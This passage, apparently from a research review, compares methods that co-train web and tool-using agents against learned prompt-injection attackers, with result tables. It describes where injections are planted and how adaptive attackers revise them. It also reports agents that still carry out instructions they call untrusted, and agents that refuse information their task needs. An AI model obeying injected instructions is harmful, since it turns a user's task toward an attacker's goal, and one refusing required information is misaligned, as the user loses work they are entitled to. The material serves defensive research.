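| Agent | No attack | Learned attackers | Kimi-K3 | Real browser, no attack |
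|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% | 25.56% |
| After stage 1 | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested | 44.44% |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% | not tested |
| Stage 2 only | 76.67% | 57.04% | not tested | not tested |

The agent's completion rate against the learned attackers rose by 9.41 percentage points, and 6.27 of those came in stage 1, before it had seen any injections. An agent that is better at filling in forms is more likely to finish despite a distraction, so a higher completion rate under attack does not always mean greater resistance to injections.

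Yet when the researchers skipped stage 1, the final agent did only 0.44 points worse against the learned attackers, apparently because practice at completing tasks in stage 2 made up for most of what it had missed. Stage 1 helped more clearly when there was no attack, where the agent did 4.67 points worse without it. The two versions used different amounts of computing power, so these differences don't precisely measure what stage 1 contributes.

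How often an agent fails under attack at tasks it completes without one is better evidence of resistance. The learned attackers made the untrained agent fail 40% to 46% of such tasks, depending on the attacker, and the fully trained agent fail 31% to 39%. The agent had therefore become somewhat harder to divert, as well as better at the tasks.

Kimi-K3 was a much stronger opponent. The fully trained agent's completion rate against it was 7.72 points higher than the untrained agent's, but its completion rate without attacks had also risen by 6.44 points. Kimi-K3 reduced task completion by about 52 points before training and 51 afterwards. The trained agent kept 38% of its attack-free completion rate, up from 31% before training. The researchers did not test the stage 1 agent against Kimi-K3, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from practice against injections.

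### What the simulator and its judge can miss

All the results under attack depend on the judge's assessment of what happened in the simulator. *AdvSim2Real* also doesn't measure whether the attacker achieved a particular goal, such as obtaining a password, so an agent that completed its form but also sent data to an attacker could still count as successful.

Only the untrained and stage 1 agents were tested in a real browser, and those tests included no attacks. A program checked whether the submitted form contained the right values and whether the agent had obeyed the other rules. The rise from 25.56% to 44.44% is good evidence that practice in the simulator taught skills that work outside it. No comparable test measured whether resistance to injections also transfers.

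The browser results also show how lenient the simulated tests were. After stage 1, the agent succeeded in the simulator but failed in the browser in 36.4% of the cases that the researchers compared, partly because the simulator accepted badly formatted actions that the browser rejected. In tasks that required choosing the cheapest item that met every condition, the agent never passed the browser check, although the judge had accepted at least 40% of its attempts in the simulator.

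The learned attackers may have been weaker than their success suggests. Each of their injection requests included text that was supposed to appear on the page. That exact text appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the learned attackers' test episodes, compared with 72% to 81% for Kimi-K3. The simulator may have worded the same notice differently, but the researchers cannot be sure that the intended attacks usually reached the agent.

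### What four related designs add

An agent can also train on attacks from a learned attacker without the two training together. In RETA, the method in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains once against a frozen agent, and the agent then trains on every successful attack. RETA shares its main parts with PIPETTE, including the reward for new attack techniques and the agent's checks for suspicious text and for actions that do not serve the user's task.

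RETA gives the agent separate rewards for resisting the injection, completing the task and reasoning correctly. Its training algorithm compares attempts on each reward separately, then adds the results. Separate comparisons matter when one kind of failure is rare. Suppose seven of eight attempts resist the injection and four of the eight finish the task. One attempt resists but does not finish, while another obeys the injection and finishes. If the two rewards were added first, both attempts would score 1 and training would treat them alike. With separate comparisons and equal weights, the attempt that resists gets −0.62 and the one that obeys gets −1.65, so training discourages obeying the injection more strongly.

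Across six adaptive attacks, RETA reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.92%. The test used only 40 difficult AgentDojo cases, so 2.92% is about one case per attack. Under these attacks, the RETA agent completed 55.8% of its tasks. Meta-SecAlign completed 69.2%, but attacks on it succeeded more often (12.5%). He et al. found that the RETA agent sometimes refused to use information that its task required, and sometimes correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out. They suggest rewarding individual steps, because a single score for the whole attempt does not measure whether each action follows from the agent's reasoning.

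*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends co-training to agents that read both a page's text and its screenshot. The paper found that attacks with a visual component worked far better than text-only attacks on MiniWob++, a collection of small web tasks, so safety training that uses only text can leave a large weakness. In DMAST, the agent first imitates a stronger model, then practises reasoning about its task without acknowledging the injection, and finally trains against an attacker through self-play. RETA's agent, by contrast, has to identify the suspicious text explicitly in its reasoning.

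CoER, the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, keeps earlier versions of both the attacker and the agent. The earlier attackers help the agent preserve its defences, and the earlier agents expose the attacker to a wider range of behaviour. The attacker can also make several injections during one task. If the agent ignores the first, the attacker can read the agent's visible actions and revise the next injection.

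After this co-training, CoER adds an imitation stage. The saved attackers challenge two stronger teacher models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a program keeps only the runs in which the teachers completed the task safely. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, then learns to copy those runs. The table shows results for 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker.

| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
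|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training against the latest opponent | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training against latest and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past opponents helped only slightly, and imitation produced most of the improvement. But the agent also needed the earlier training to reach such a low rate. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the untrained model on the same kind of teacher runs, attacks succeeded in 6.0% of cases. When they used teacher runs with fixed attacks instead, the rate was 15.0%. Co-training therefore gave the agent a better starting point and supplied attacks that led to more useful examples. The method still depends on a teacher that already resists the attacks, such as GLM-5.2, which was vulnerable in only 0.4% of cases.

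*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of training environments by using language models to write working programs that simulate services with their own data and tools. The system looks for text fields that one tool can change and another can read, such as the body of an email. It records which of these fields the agent reads during an ordinary task and plants an injection in one of them. Other programs check the final state of the simulated service to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attack succeeded.

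This process produced 60 environments for training and 28 others for testing. In the tests, attack success against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% to 59.14% across six ways of presenting an injection. Injections worked better when the agent read them early in its task or near the end of a tool output. Mou and colleagues report that training on ToolHazard's data improved security on their own benchmark and AgentDojo without reducing the agent's usefulness. ToolHazard creates training environments and attacks, but its attacker does not train alongside the agent.

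In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender together on a wider range of tasks. The attacker learns to construct hostile tasks for tool-using agents, and the defender learns to complete them safely. The researchers report better resistance with no loss of general ability.

### When an attack makes the task impossible

An attacker rewarded when the agent fails can get that reward by making the task impossible. Suppose an injection in AdvSim2Real causes the simulator to replace a form's submit button with a warning. All three previously successful runs would then fail, giving the attacker a reward of 1, compared with 2/3 for an injection that misled the agent in two of them. Training would therefore favour injections that break the page over those that deceive the agent.

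No attempt on such a page succeeds, so the agent cannot learn from it how to finish the task. At best, it learns to avoid the particular action the attacker wanted. The researchers check that the requested notice appears in the simulator's page, but not that the necessary buttons and fields are still there.

Real attackers may want to block a task, so developers should keep some attacks of this kind in their tests. For training, they could run a known solution on the altered page and discard the attack if that solution no longer works. The success-flip reward shows that the task was possible before the injection, but not that it remained possible afterwards, so this check is still needed.

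ARLAS and CoER make this problem less likely by rewarding the attacker for a specific harmful result, so it gains nothing extra if the agent merely fails its task. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also avoid making one side's reward the exact opposite of the other's when they train language models to be safe and helpful. They base rewards on comparisons between pairs of responses instead of scoring each response separately, which they suggest may make the rewards harder to exploit.

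### Attackers from outside the training

An agent can resist the attacker it trained with much better than it resists others. In AdvSim2Real, the agent's gains varied even among the three new learned attackers. The fully trained agent's task completion rate was higher than the stage 1 agent's by 5.78 points against the first attacker, 2.54 against the second and 1.11 against the third. These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of the variation.

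Zhang and colleagues tested CoER more thoroughly. They let four saved attackers make two attempts at each case, and at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt. They also froze the finished agent and continued training an attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker had already trained with earlier versions of the agent, and it may have succeeded too rarely to learn much. It also came from the same base model as the agent, and a different model might find other weaknesses.

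A test on AgentLAB, a benchmark not used in training, supports this concern. With GPT-5.4 writing adaptive attacks, the attack success rate was 37.4% against the untrained agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the final imitation stage. Imitation had almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but it barely lowered GPT-5.4's success rate. It did help the agent finish its work, raising the share of tasks completed safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.
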